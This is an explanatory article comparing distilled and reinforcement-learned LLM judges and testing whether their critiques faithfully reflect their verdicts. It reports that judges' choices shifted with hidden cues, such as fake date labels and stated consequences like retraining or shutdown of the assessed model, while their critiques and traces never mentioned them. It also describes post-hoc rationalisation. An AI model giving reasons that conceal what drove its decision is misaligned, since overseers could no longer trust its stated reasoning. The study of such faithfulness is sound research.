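# Judges that imitate a teacher's critiques and judges trained by reinforcement learning: whose reasoning is more faithful?

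## What are the two kinds of judge, and what makes a critique faithful?

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses the answers of other models. It reads a request and one or two answers, then gives a verdict, either a score or a choice of the better answer. Most judges also write a critique, a few sentences of reasons for the verdict. Developers use judges to test and rank models and to label training data for new ones, as Mukherjee and Sitaram describe in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026).

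The main attraction of using a model as a judge is its low cost. For a test set in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people compare pairs of answers and write down their reasons. Each comparison took about 12 minutes at $25 an hour, or roughly $5, and training a model can take many thousands of comparisons. In a survey of reward design, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write that labels from a model cost much less than labels from people but carry the model's biases, such as a preference for its own outputs or for answers in a certain position.

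Much of this work uses preference pairs, each consisting of one request, two answers to it, and a record of which answer is better. Developers test a judge by checking its choices against the record, and they can train it on the same kind of data. Judges' biases can lead to many errors. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one, and on it Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. A verdict alone doesn't reveal such a mistake, but a critique might if it is connected to how the judge reached the verdict.

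### Imitation and reward

A distilled judge learns by imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes critiques and verdicts for many answers (in some datasets people write them). The student then trains on these texts, learning to give a higher probability to each next word. Prometheus, Auto-J and Shepherd were trained this way. The student is trained to match both the critique and the verdict, so its critiques come to resemble the teacher's. But the training doesn't check that the student's verdict depends on its critique. The student could learn to predict each separately from the request and the answers.

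An outcome-trained judge, such as J1 or JudgeLRM, is trained by reinforcement learning. It reads a preference pair, writes its own reasons, often as a long step-by-step trace, and gives a verdict. A program compares the verdict with the recorded preference. If they match, training makes both the reasons and the verdict more likely next time. Training does not reward the content of the critique itself. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that two judges that reach the right verdict equally often therefore get the same reward, however different their reasons.

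Imitation shapes the text of the critique directly, while reward affects it only through the verdict. Neither method directly trains the link between critique and verdict. Reward indirectly encourages that link by reinforcing reasoning that helps the judge get hard pairs right, but not when the judge can get them right without the reasoning.

### Why the critique comes first

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. A critique can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes first. Prompts usually put the critique first. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, prompts the judge to compare the two answers, give a short explanation and only then print its choice.

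The evidence is mixed on whether giving reasons before the verdict improves it. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) showed that the order affects the scores given by judges of dialogue. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reason before the verdict kept to the same verdict in about 91% of bias tests, against about 85% for models that do not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent without the explanation, though a few strong ones held steady or improved slightly on harder comparisons. But *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a judge that agreed better with people when it gave the score first, and needed about 10 tokens instead of 150. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges and found that asking for reasons raised the average score for agreement with people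 by 1.4 points when the judge assessed five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when it assessed each criterion separately.

Results this uneven suggest that critiques don't always determine a judge's decision. Putting the critique first allows it to influence the decision, but whether it does so in a given judge has to be measured.

### One summary, four critiques

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article in under 50 words. Answer A has 46 words, and Answer B has 70, set out in neat bullets. The judge picks A, which is right because B breaks the limit. Here are four ways it could have reached that verdict, each with a critique that ends "A is better".

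| Critique | How the judge reached its verdict | Causal reliance | Disclosure | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A has 46 words and keeps to the limit. B has 70 and breaks it." | It worked out the lengths while writing, and they decided the matter. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The same words as critique 1. | It noticed on first reading that B was too long, and had settled on A before it wrote anything. | no | yes | yes |
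| 3. "B gives a figure that is not in the article." (The figure is in the article.) | It believed its own mistake. Otherwise the bullets would have won it over to B. | yes | yes | no |
| 4. "A is plain and easy to follow." | A note in the prompt said that an expert wrote A. The note set it looking for things to praise in A, and the praise decided the matter. | yes | no | yes, weakly |

Causal reliance is how much the verdict would change if someone cut the critique short or altered it. If "46" is changed to "64", critique 1 puts both answers over the limit, and the judge may well switch to the one with the bullets. The judge still picks A after the same change in critique 2.

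A critique has disclosure if it mentions the factors that influenced the verdict. Critique 4 lacks disclosure because it doesn't mention the note. If the note were moved to answer B, the judge would describe B as easy to follow.

A critique is sound if its claims are true and support the verdict, whatever caused the verdict. Anyone with the article and a word counter can check soundness without access to the judge, but checking reliance or disclosure requires running the judge again under changed conditions.

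All four critiques read equally well, but fluency is not evidence for any of the three properties. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a model that gives a plausible reason should be credited with producing reasons, but not with identifying the source of a decision.

The word "faithful" is looser than these terms. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives the common definition, that a faithful explanation reflects how a decision was made. Causal reliance and disclosure both bear on that, but soundness does not. Researchers have tended to use the word for only one of the two. As Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, some count an explanation as faithful if the answer depends on it, while others look for factors it leaves out. This causes trouble with Critique 2, which honestly reports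 a decision the judge had already made, and so fails under the first usage but passes under the second.

### Two ways for the link to break

In one kind of failure, the verdict contradicts the critique. The judge writes that B is over the limit, then picks B anyway because of the bullets. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found something similar in fact-checking judges. The judges could answer that the evidence was conflicting, but they declared some claims with conflicting evidence supported or refuted. When Xu asked about the evidence in a fresh conversation, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong in this way. The parallel is imperfect because they recognised the conflict in a separate conversation, not in their own critiques.

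The other kind of failure is a post-hoc critique, in which the judge has already reached a verdict and writes reasons to fit it. Critique 2 is a harmless case because the reason it gives is also the real one. The harmful case is a judge that favours A because A came first, then cites A's merits to justify the verdict.

A reader can often catch the first failure, because the critique and the verdict disagree. The second failure produces no such mismatch. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people judges' critiques to read without the request or the answers, and asked which answer each critique favoured. Where the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers recovered that wrong verdict from 87% of the critiques and the right one from 2%. Post-hoc reasoning would produce this agreement between critique and verdict, but so would reasoning that led the judge to a mistake, as in critique 3, so the agreement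 cannot show which came first.

### Three families of test

To measure causal reliance, researchers cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each step, asked for an answer based on the reasoning so far, and recorded the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. A flat line suggests that the answer was settled before the reasoning began, while a rising line suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answer. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a finer version of this test, removing one sentence at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions for the following text shift.

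Swapping is a third option. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) the judge kept its original instructions but received reasoning that it had produced under a different set of criteria, and its preference shifted with the borrowed reasoning. (That judge reasons in a compressed form which people cannot read, so the result concerns reliance only.)

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different outputs and explanations on identical runs, so an experimenter who alters a critique has to know how often the verdict changes when the critique is unchanged. A subtler problem is that the judge did not write the altered critique. In their work on judges' internal activations, Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between showing that changing a component can change the verdict and showing that the judge used that component to decide. They claim only the first, and experimenters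 who alter critiques should likewise claim only that the change can affect the verdict.

To test disclosure, an experimenter inserts a misleading cue into the prompt, checks whether the verdict changes, and then looks for the cue in the critique. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached made-up labels to pairs of answers, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its critiques never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points on factual questions, also without a mention. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its critiques on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, with prompts that described the consequences of the judge's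 verdicts, such as the retraining or shutdown of the model under assessment. The verdicts shifted, but none of 4,560 reasoning traces mentioned these consequences.

Counting mentions is a crude measure, though, because a critique can repeat a cue in order to reject it, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) observes. The test should look for a statement that the cue influenced the answer. Even then, it covers only the cue that the experimenter thought of, so a judge may disclose the influence of an expert label without mentioning that it also favors answers with bullet points.

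Checking whether a critique is sound requires comparing it with reference reasons, usually written by people. The critique must first be split into single claims. The instructions in *EnGRICH* (2026) tell the model doing this to keep vague and unsupported claims as they are, and never to infer a reason from the verdict. A match with human reasons is informative, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that critiques behind correct verdicts covered 36 to 39% of the human reasoning, compared with 21 to 23% for critiques behind wrong ones. But a critique may also give a good reason that the human annotator left out.

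Some researchers therefore don't use references. Sun and colleagues check whether each claim is supported by the answers, whether the critique covers the issues that matter, and whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. (They use "soundness" only for the first check, but the definition above also includes the third.) *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a separate auditor to decide whether an explanation logically supports the accompanying verdict. This tests only half of soundness, because false claims can also logically support a verdict.

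A critique that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the others. Critique 4 would do well on a cutting test, because the verdict does depend on the praise, but it would fail a cue test. Lewis-Lim and colleagues observed mismatches in both directions. Some reasoning steered the model towards a cue without mentioning it, and some acknowledged the cue while the model's confidence hardly changed. On soundness, Sun and colleagues state that their checks on the quality of critiques do not establish that the critiques reflect how the model decided.

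### Source labels and verdicts: "Faithful or Fabricated?"

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) ran a causal test on five judges, all general open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr). Each judge made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of a document. In the main experiments, both summaries came from the same language model and said the same thing in different words. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

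The texts stayed fixed while the labels changed, attributing each summary to a language model or an older extraction program. In four conditions, the judges saw no labels, the standard labels (first summary from the language model, second from the program), the same labels swapped, or a badge that carried no information. In a fifth, they judged under swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones. The plain prompt asked for the verdict first and a short explanation after it, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. The experiment is therefore a cue test and does not measure causal reliance.

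Under the plain prompt without labels, each judge chose the first summary about half the time, between 460 and 550 times in 1,000. None ever answered "tie", although the prompt allowed it. With the standard labels, Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary all 1,000 times, Llama 860 times and Qwen 750 times, so something other than the text was clearly influencing the verdicts.

The safest reading is that the presence of labels disturbed the verdicts, but the evidence that the judges preferred one source over the other is weak. If they simply favoured the language-model label, they should have switched to the second summary when the labels were swapped, yet they still chose the first between 750 and 1,000 times. The empty badge also shifted four of the five judges towards the first summary, and Qwen towards the second. The paper's separate breakdown of these shifts does not match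 its counts for the swapped labels, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

When the judges learned the "true" labels after a first verdict, they changed that verdict in 76 to 85% of cases. Their explanations changed too, even where the verdict stayed the same, but the reported size of that change is hard to believe. Tapwal and colleagues report distances of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, on a scale where 0.5 already means that two texts have nothing in common, yet these were short comments on the same pair of summaries. The reported share of explanations whose wording leaned towards the label is more plausible, ranging from about 43% for Mistral to 10% or less for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr.

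Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that puts the evidence first. The judge writes notes on each criterion with quotations, may not change them afterwards, scores the summaries from the notes alone, and only then ranks them. With this prompt, the judges changed their verdict after the reveal in only 5 to 22% of cases, and the standard labels made almost no difference to their choices. They also called between 82 and 94% of the pairs a tie when they saw no labels. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a label has little chance to affect the choice of a judge that nearly always declares a tie. A harder test would use pairs in which one summary is better and the label favours the other.

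## How is a judge distilled from a teacher's critiques?

The five judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested were general models that were only prompted to judge. Developers of distilled judges instead fine-tune a smaller model on thousands of critiques. In 2023 the main alternative was to pay for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, estimated that using GPT-4 to assess four models in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. OpenAI could also change GPT-4 at any time, which made results hard to reproduce.

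The judge Prometheus scores one answer against a rubric that the user supplies. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Auto-J, which can score one answer or compare two. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that only writes critiques. All three are now outdated because they start from 2023 base models, but later distilled judges have kept much of their training method.

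| | Prometheus | Auto-J | Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-Chat, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Llama-2-Chat, 13 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion |
| Writer of the critiques | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | forum users and hired annotators |
| Training data | 100,000 critiques | 3,436 comparisons and 960 scored answers | about 8,000 critiques |
| Did the writer know the verdict in advance? | yes | no | no set verdict, but the annotators saw a correct answer |
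| Output order | critique, then a score from 1 to 5 | critique, then a choice or a score from 1 to 10 | critique only |
| Headline result | correlation of 0.897 with human scores (GPT-4: 0.882) | agreed with people on 54.8% of pairs (GPT-4: 61.9%) | people preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 49.6% of the time |

### The three recipes

Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 requests, each with a reference answer that would score 5. It then wrote five more answers to each request, one for each score from 1 to 5, and a critique of each answer. Prometheus, the judge trained on this data, reads the request, the answer, the rubric and the reference answer, then writes a critique, followed by a fixed marker and the score.

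The correlation of 0.897 comes from only 45 test items, none of them about mathematics or code. On the same kind of items, annotators preferred Prometheus's critiques to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mostly for being too general, and Prometheus's mostly for being too harsh.

Annotators can prefer a critique that contains a false claim, as one of the paper's examples shows. Just after sunrise, a man stands facing a pole, and the pole's shadow falls to his right. A morning shadow points west, so he is facing south. ChatGPT had concluded that he was facing east. GPT-4's critique gave south as the right answer and scored ChatGPT 3 out of 5. Prometheus scored it 1 and wrongly said that the man was facing west. The annotators preferred Prometheus's critique because they found GPT-4's too abstract.

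To train Auto-J, Li and colleagues took real requests, each with two answers and a human preference, and sorted the requests into 58 types, such as planning or writing an email. They wrote criteria for each type and gave them to GPT-4, which named the factors that separated the two answers and then made its choice. For single answers, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, merged the two, and gave a score at the end. Li and colleagues added a copy of every comparison with the two answers swapped, to make Auto-J less sensitive to answer order.

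In the test of Auto-J, a verdict counted only if it matched the human one and stayed the same when the answers were swapped. People could also call a tie. ChatGPT scored 42.7% on this test. People also compared Auto-J's critiques of single answers with GPT-4's, and preferred Auto-J's in 46% of cases and GPT-4's in 36%.

A judge trained by imitation can pick up a bias from the instructions given to its teacher. For single answers, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only about shortcomings, and just 7 of the 960 scores in the training data are 8 or higher. In a case they present as a success, Auto-J assesses instructions for grilling salmon. It writes that cooking times are missing, then quotes the cooking times. It also finds too little on how to tell when the fish is done, although the answer says to wait until it flakes with a fork. Auto-J gives the answer 5 out of 10.

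Wang and colleagues trained Shepherd on critiques written by people instead of a stronger model. They collected discussions from Stack Exchange and 16 question-and-answer sections of Reddit, and treated replies to an answer as critiques of it. They kept a critique that called an answer wrong only if the critique had more net votes than the answer. They also added 1,317 critiques from hired annotators, who could see a correct answer.

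Shepherd gives its verdict, if it gives one, within the prose of its critique. One training example, about a web browser feature, begins "You are obviously wrong, because". The verdict comes first, so the reasons that follow can't influence it. Shepherd also puts the verdict first when assessing an answer that says frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. It calls the answer inaccurate, then offers a correction that says nearly the same thing as the answer. Human raters gave the top mark for helpfulness to more of Shepherd's critiques than ChatGPT's, but they also found that more of Shepherd's critiques were wrong about whether the answer was correct.

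### What the writer knew

Prometheus is a clear case of label-conditioned critiques. The prompt gave GPT-4 a score and asked for an answer that would earn it, along with a critique that explained why and stated the score in its last sentence. GPT-4 therefore never had to judge how good the answer was. The critiques may still be well grounded, because GPT-4 wrote the answer and could describe the flaws it had just put there. The teacher's critiques are post-hoc, but that doesn't by itself make the student's critiques post-hoc.

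The assigned scores also differ from GPT-4's own judgement. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 score such answers without telling it the intended scores, its scores correlated with the intended ones at about 0.74. On a different test set, two rounds of GPT-4's own scoring correlated at 0.93. Prometheus predicted the intended scores better than its teacher did, with a correlation of 0.86. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the test answers being so similar to the training data. On three test sets from other sources, Prometheus's scores correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.47.

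For Auto-J's data, by contrast, GPT-4 did not see the human preference and wrote its reasons before its choice, so the reasons could at least have shaped the choice. Li and colleagues then threw out every comparison where GPT-4 disagreed with the human label. This filter removes wrong verdicts but, like the reward for an outcome-trained judge, lets through critiques that reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

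In all three projects, the critique writers had information that the student lacks when it is in use. GPT-4 had the score when it wrote critiques for Prometheus. For Auto-J it had the criteria, which Li and colleagues left out of the student's input because models trained with them often just paraphrased them. Shepherd's annotators had the correct answer. A writer who has the correct answer can say confidently what is wrong, and a student trained on such critiques learns to sound just as confident, whether or not it can find the errors. This may partly explain the false claims about the shadow, the salmon and the frogs, though three examples aren't enough to establish it.

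The student also inherits omissions from the teacher's critiques. Suppose a teacher's verdicts are biased towards answers with an expert's name attached, but its critiques never mention the name. A student that learns to imitate both the verdicts and the critiques well will have the same bias and will also leave it out of its critiques.

### The fine-tuning loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the student to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly it predicts the teacher's text. Let x be the input (the request, the answers and any rubric), c₁ to c_T the tokens of the teacher's critique, and v the verdict, here a single token. The loss for one training example is

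L = − log p(c₁ | x) − log p(c₂ | x, c₁) − … − log p(c_T | x, c₁ … c_T₋₁) − log p(v | x, c₁ … c_T)

Each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the text before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds 0 to the loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and tokens in the input add nothing. Prometheus and Auto-J are both trained this way, and Kim and colleagues found that Prometheus judged poorly if the loss also covered the instruction.

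If a critique has 200 tokens and the verdict is one token, "A" or "B", the verdict is one of 201 terms in the loss. If the critique tokens add 1 each on average, a student that gives each verdict a 50% chance has a loss of 200.69, while one that always predicts the teacher's verdict with certainty has a loss of 200, which is about 0.35% lower. The student could gain as much by predicting the wording of the critique 0.35% better, for example by picking up the teacher's stock phrases.

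The training gives verdicts more weight than this count suggests, because much of the judging happens inside the critique. In the earlier example of the 50-word summary, the teacher writes "B has 70 and breaks it". To predict "breaks" rather than "keeps to", the student has to work out something about B. After that sentence, the verdict is easy to predict. It can be even easier with Prometheus, because if the teacher's closing sentence with the score stays in the training text, the student only has to copy the number.

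So the last term of the loss mostly teaches the student to infer the verdict from a finished critique. The student assesses the answer earlier, at the few tokens where the critique could have become either favorable or unfavorable. The loss gives these tokens no extra weight, so "breaks" counts as much as "the".

### The teacher's critique in training, the student's own in use

During training, the student predicts the verdict after reading the teacher's critique, even if it would have written a different critique. In use, it writes its own critique, token by token, and then predicts the verdict. Researchers call this kind of mismatch exposure bias.

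Suppose the student in the earlier example miscounts and writes that A has 64 words instead of 46. The teacher's critiques contained few such errors, so training has hardly prepared the student to handle one. If it relies on its critique, it may well choose B, which is wrong. If it has learned to predict the verdict directly from the request and the summaries, it correctly picks A, but without using its critique.

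The fine-tuning loss is nearly the same for these two students. In the training data, the teacher's critique and the answers nearly always support the same verdict, so a student can predict it from either one. The students would differ only on examples where the critique and the answers support different verdicts, and the recipes for Prometheus and Auto-J include no such examples. The papers also disagree on how much the critiques help the verdicts, since training on verdicts alone hurt Prometheus but made no difference to Auto-J.

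The student's critique also varies from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues ran Prometheus with random sampling because it did not write meaningful critiques when it always chose the most likely token. To compare two answers, they scored each one separately and, if the scores were equal, ran Prometheus again until they differed. For two answers of similar quality, chance could decide the winner, and each critique would still read like an explanation of its score.

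### From short critiques to reasoning traces

The next version, *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), can both score single answers and compare pairs. Kim, Suk and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a new base model (Mistral 7B or the larger Mixtral 8x7B) on the original Prometheus critiques and another on a version of the data rearranged into pairs, then merged the weights of the two copies. On eight test sets, the merged judge agreed with people and with commercial judges better than any other open judge they tried. *M-Prometheus* (2025) adapts the method to judges for many languages.

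*SRR-Judge* (2026) calls distillation a central strategy for building small, efficient judges. Its judge works on search agents, which are models that look things up over many steps. It rates and improves each step instead of scoring a finished answer.

Newer teachers are reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, and students can now be trained to copy that trace. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters first learned to reproduce the reasoning traces of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, and were then trained by reinforcement learning. Judges that skipped the copying stage agreed less with gpt-oss-120b.

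Accuracy is a good reason for the change. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave many models the same judging prompt and 350 hard pairs of answers. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace first, got 57% right. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview got 73% and 75%. o3-mini's accuracy rose from 71% at the low reasoning setting to 81% at the high one.

Traces are also produced differently from the critiques used to train Prometheus. GPT-4 wrote those critiques to explain a score it had been given. A reasoning model writes its trace while working toward its own verdict, and may try out an idea, check it and drop it, so a student can learn from examples in which the assessment changes along the way. But the trace may still be unfaithful. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1's verdicts shifted with the stated consequences, although its traces never mentioned them.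 The loss is also weighted more heavily toward the reasoning, since after a trace of 5,000 tokens the verdict is one of 5,001 terms.

### How accurate and consistent are distilled judges?

JudgeBench is also the main test of fine-tuned judges on hard material. Its pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair, GPT-4o wrote both the correct answer and the one with a mistake, so the two have a similar style and almost the same average length. A judge therefore gains little by preferring the longer or better-looking answer.

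Tan and colleagues showed each judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge scored a point if it picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. The "inconsistent" figures are the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts differed.

| Judge | Correct | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
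| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| JudgeLM, 33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Skywork critic, 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |

JudgeLM is another judge distilled from GPT-4. The Skywork critics, which the company Skywork trained on a mix of public and private critique data, did much better than the rest.

Tan and colleagues write that all the fine-tuned judges except Skywork's fall well below random guessing, which they set at 50%. That baseline is too high for this way of scoring, because a judge that guesses independently for each order gets both right only 25% of the time. Against a 25% baseline, all the judges in the table beat chance, the Skywork critics by about 30 points and the others by roughly 10 to 15.

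Most of the shortfall comes from inconsistency. Prometheus 2 7B gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 47.7% of pairs and was right on 34.9% of all pairs, so it was right on about 73% of the pairs where it was consistent. The same calculation gives 67% for the 8x7B version and 66% and 70% for the Skywork critics. The pairs on which a judge is consistent are probably easier for it, so these figures overstate the accuracy of the less consistent judges. Even so, the older judges seem to differ from Skywork's mainly in how often the order of the answers changes their verdicts.

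When a judge picks the first answer in both orders, its two critiques favour different answers, so at least one supports the wrong verdict. If neither critique mentions the order, both lack disclosure. Tan and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so we don't know how often this happened.

Some of the weak results have little to do with imitation. JudgeLM could read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. It also gives its scores before its explanation, and they stopped its output after 16 tokens, so it wrote no real critique. The version of Prometheus 2 with extra training data gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 runs, writing things like "10/10" or "Neither A nor B" instead of a choice.

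The base model matters as well. Mistral 7B, the base of the smaller Prometheus 2, got only about 7% right with either of two prompts. It nearly always chose the first answer with one prompt and declared a tie with the other. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% without any training as a judge, slightly more than the best Prometheus 2. Skywork's fine-tuning raised that model's score by 12.6 points.

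Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems, and most were about as good at solving as at judging. GPT-4o, for instance, solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. This suggests a limit to what a student model can learn by copying critiques. It can learn to write that a proof fails at the third step, but it needs some skill in mathematics to write this only when it is true.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, an easier set of conversations, and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini went from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set. A general-purpose model can thus be as sensitive to order on hard pairs as some of the distilled judges of 2024. The judges the paper names are all general-purpose models, so the results don't show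 whether newer distilled judges have improved.

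## How is a judge trained by reinforcement learning on its verdicts?

Training a judge by reinforcement learning requires preference pairs but no written critiques. The method comes from training reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve mathematics and coding problems from two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning between the required tags. J1 and JudgeLRM apply this method to judging.

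### Pairs with a known answer

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made 22,000 pairs of answers for training without asking people for preferences. About 17,000 pairs start from requests that users had typed to chatbots. A language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original request. The other 5,000 use mathematics problems, where the worse answer does not match the known solution. The way each pair was made therefore determines which answer is better, even when a request has no single correct answer. But the worse answer in each chat pair responds to a slightly different request, so a judge may get these pairs right just by checking whether each answer fits the request, and learn little about errors in answers that do fit.

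*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 existing pairs of answers, with each answer scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4. A verdict counts as right if it agrees with GPT-4. GPT-4 is thus a teacher for the judge's verdicts but not for its critiques, and the judge can pick up GPT-4's biases through the reward.

### What earns a reward

J1 gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a reward for correct formatting, but it brought no noticeable improvement. During training, the thoughts J1 writes before its verdict settled at around 500 tokens. In them, J1 typically lists criteria, works out a reference answer and rechecks the two answers it is judging against that reference.

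Each pair enters the same training batch twice, with the answers swapped the second time. In a stricter version, J1 gets the reward only if it is right in both orders. With this stricter reward, the 8-billion-parameter J1 changed its verdict after a swap on 29% of pairs in one large test set, down from 37%. On JudgeBench, the set of hard pairs described earlier, the share fell only from 28% to 26%. A reward on verdicts can therefore weaken a hidden influence, such as the order of the answers, without the critique mentioning it, but in this case much of the influence remained.

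Another version of J1 scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. It earns the reward if the better answer gets the higher score. The reward is therefore a cruder signal about each critique, since a good critique of one answer goes unrewarded if the judge scores the other answer too high. Even so, this version was right on 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs, against 45.4% for the stricter pairwise version.

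JudgeLRM writes its reasoning and then a score for each answer. Its reward adds up four terms.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the tags are correct and in order, −0.5 if a score is outside the range 1 to 10, −1 for severe errors |
| Relation | 2 if the scores rank the answers as GPT-4 did, otherwise −1.5 |
| Absolute | 1 if both scores equal GPT-4's, 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total, otherwise 0 |
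| Confidence | 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's, otherwise 0 |

Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 5. JudgeLRM receives a reward of 4.2 if it outputs the same scores, 3.6 for 7 and 6, 3.2 for 10 and 2, and −0.5 for 5 and 8. Chen, Hu and colleagues write that this reward design promotes "faithful reasoning", but no term in the reward depends on what the reasoning contains. They also tried adding a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, which made the judge slightly worse.

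### One group of eight outputs

Both judges learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge randomly samples several outputs for the same prompt. A program computes the reward for each, and the update makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Take the earlier request for a summary of under 50 words, where Answer A has 46 words and Answer B has 70. Suppose the judge writes eight outputs and six of them pick A. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each output then gets an advantage:

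advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

This is (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 for each of the six right outputs and (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73 for each of the two wrong ones.

The critiques don't affect these numbers. For example, four of the six right outputs might count the words correctly, one might falsely claim that B contains an invented figure, and one might only praise A's style. All six get +0.58. One of the wrong outputs might also count the words correctly but pick B because of its bullets. It gets −1.73, and since the advantage applies to every token of an output, the update also makes its correct word count less likely. If the outputs are equally long, the correct count's total weight in the update is 4 × 0.58 − 1.73 = 0.58, the same as the false claim's weight from its one output. Over thousands of groups, such coincidences average out, and a type of critique becomes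 more common if the right verdict follows it more often than average.

The full update has two brakes, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, set out for their own judge. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, the update tries to increase

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage)

where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a right output has become 20% more likely, there is nothing more to gain from it in that update. The second brake is a penalty for drifting away from the judge as it was before reinforcement learning. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and RM-R1 gives it a small weight of 0.001.

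If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small judge of computer code, shows that the strength of the learning signal is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right on that pair. The signal is 0.5 when p is 50%, 0.43 at 75%, 0.22 at 95% and zero at 100%. So once the judge reliably gets a pair right, the reward no longer affects its critiques of that pair, however poor they are.

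This can stall training. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of single steps in mathematical solutions, using four outputs per prompt. The four verdicts soon tended to be identical, and progress stopped after about 200 updates. To fix this, the researchers raised the upper limit on ρ to 1.28 so that unusual outputs could gain probability faster. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other variants of GRPO, including one that omits division by the standard deviation and one that discards prompts on which every output fails.

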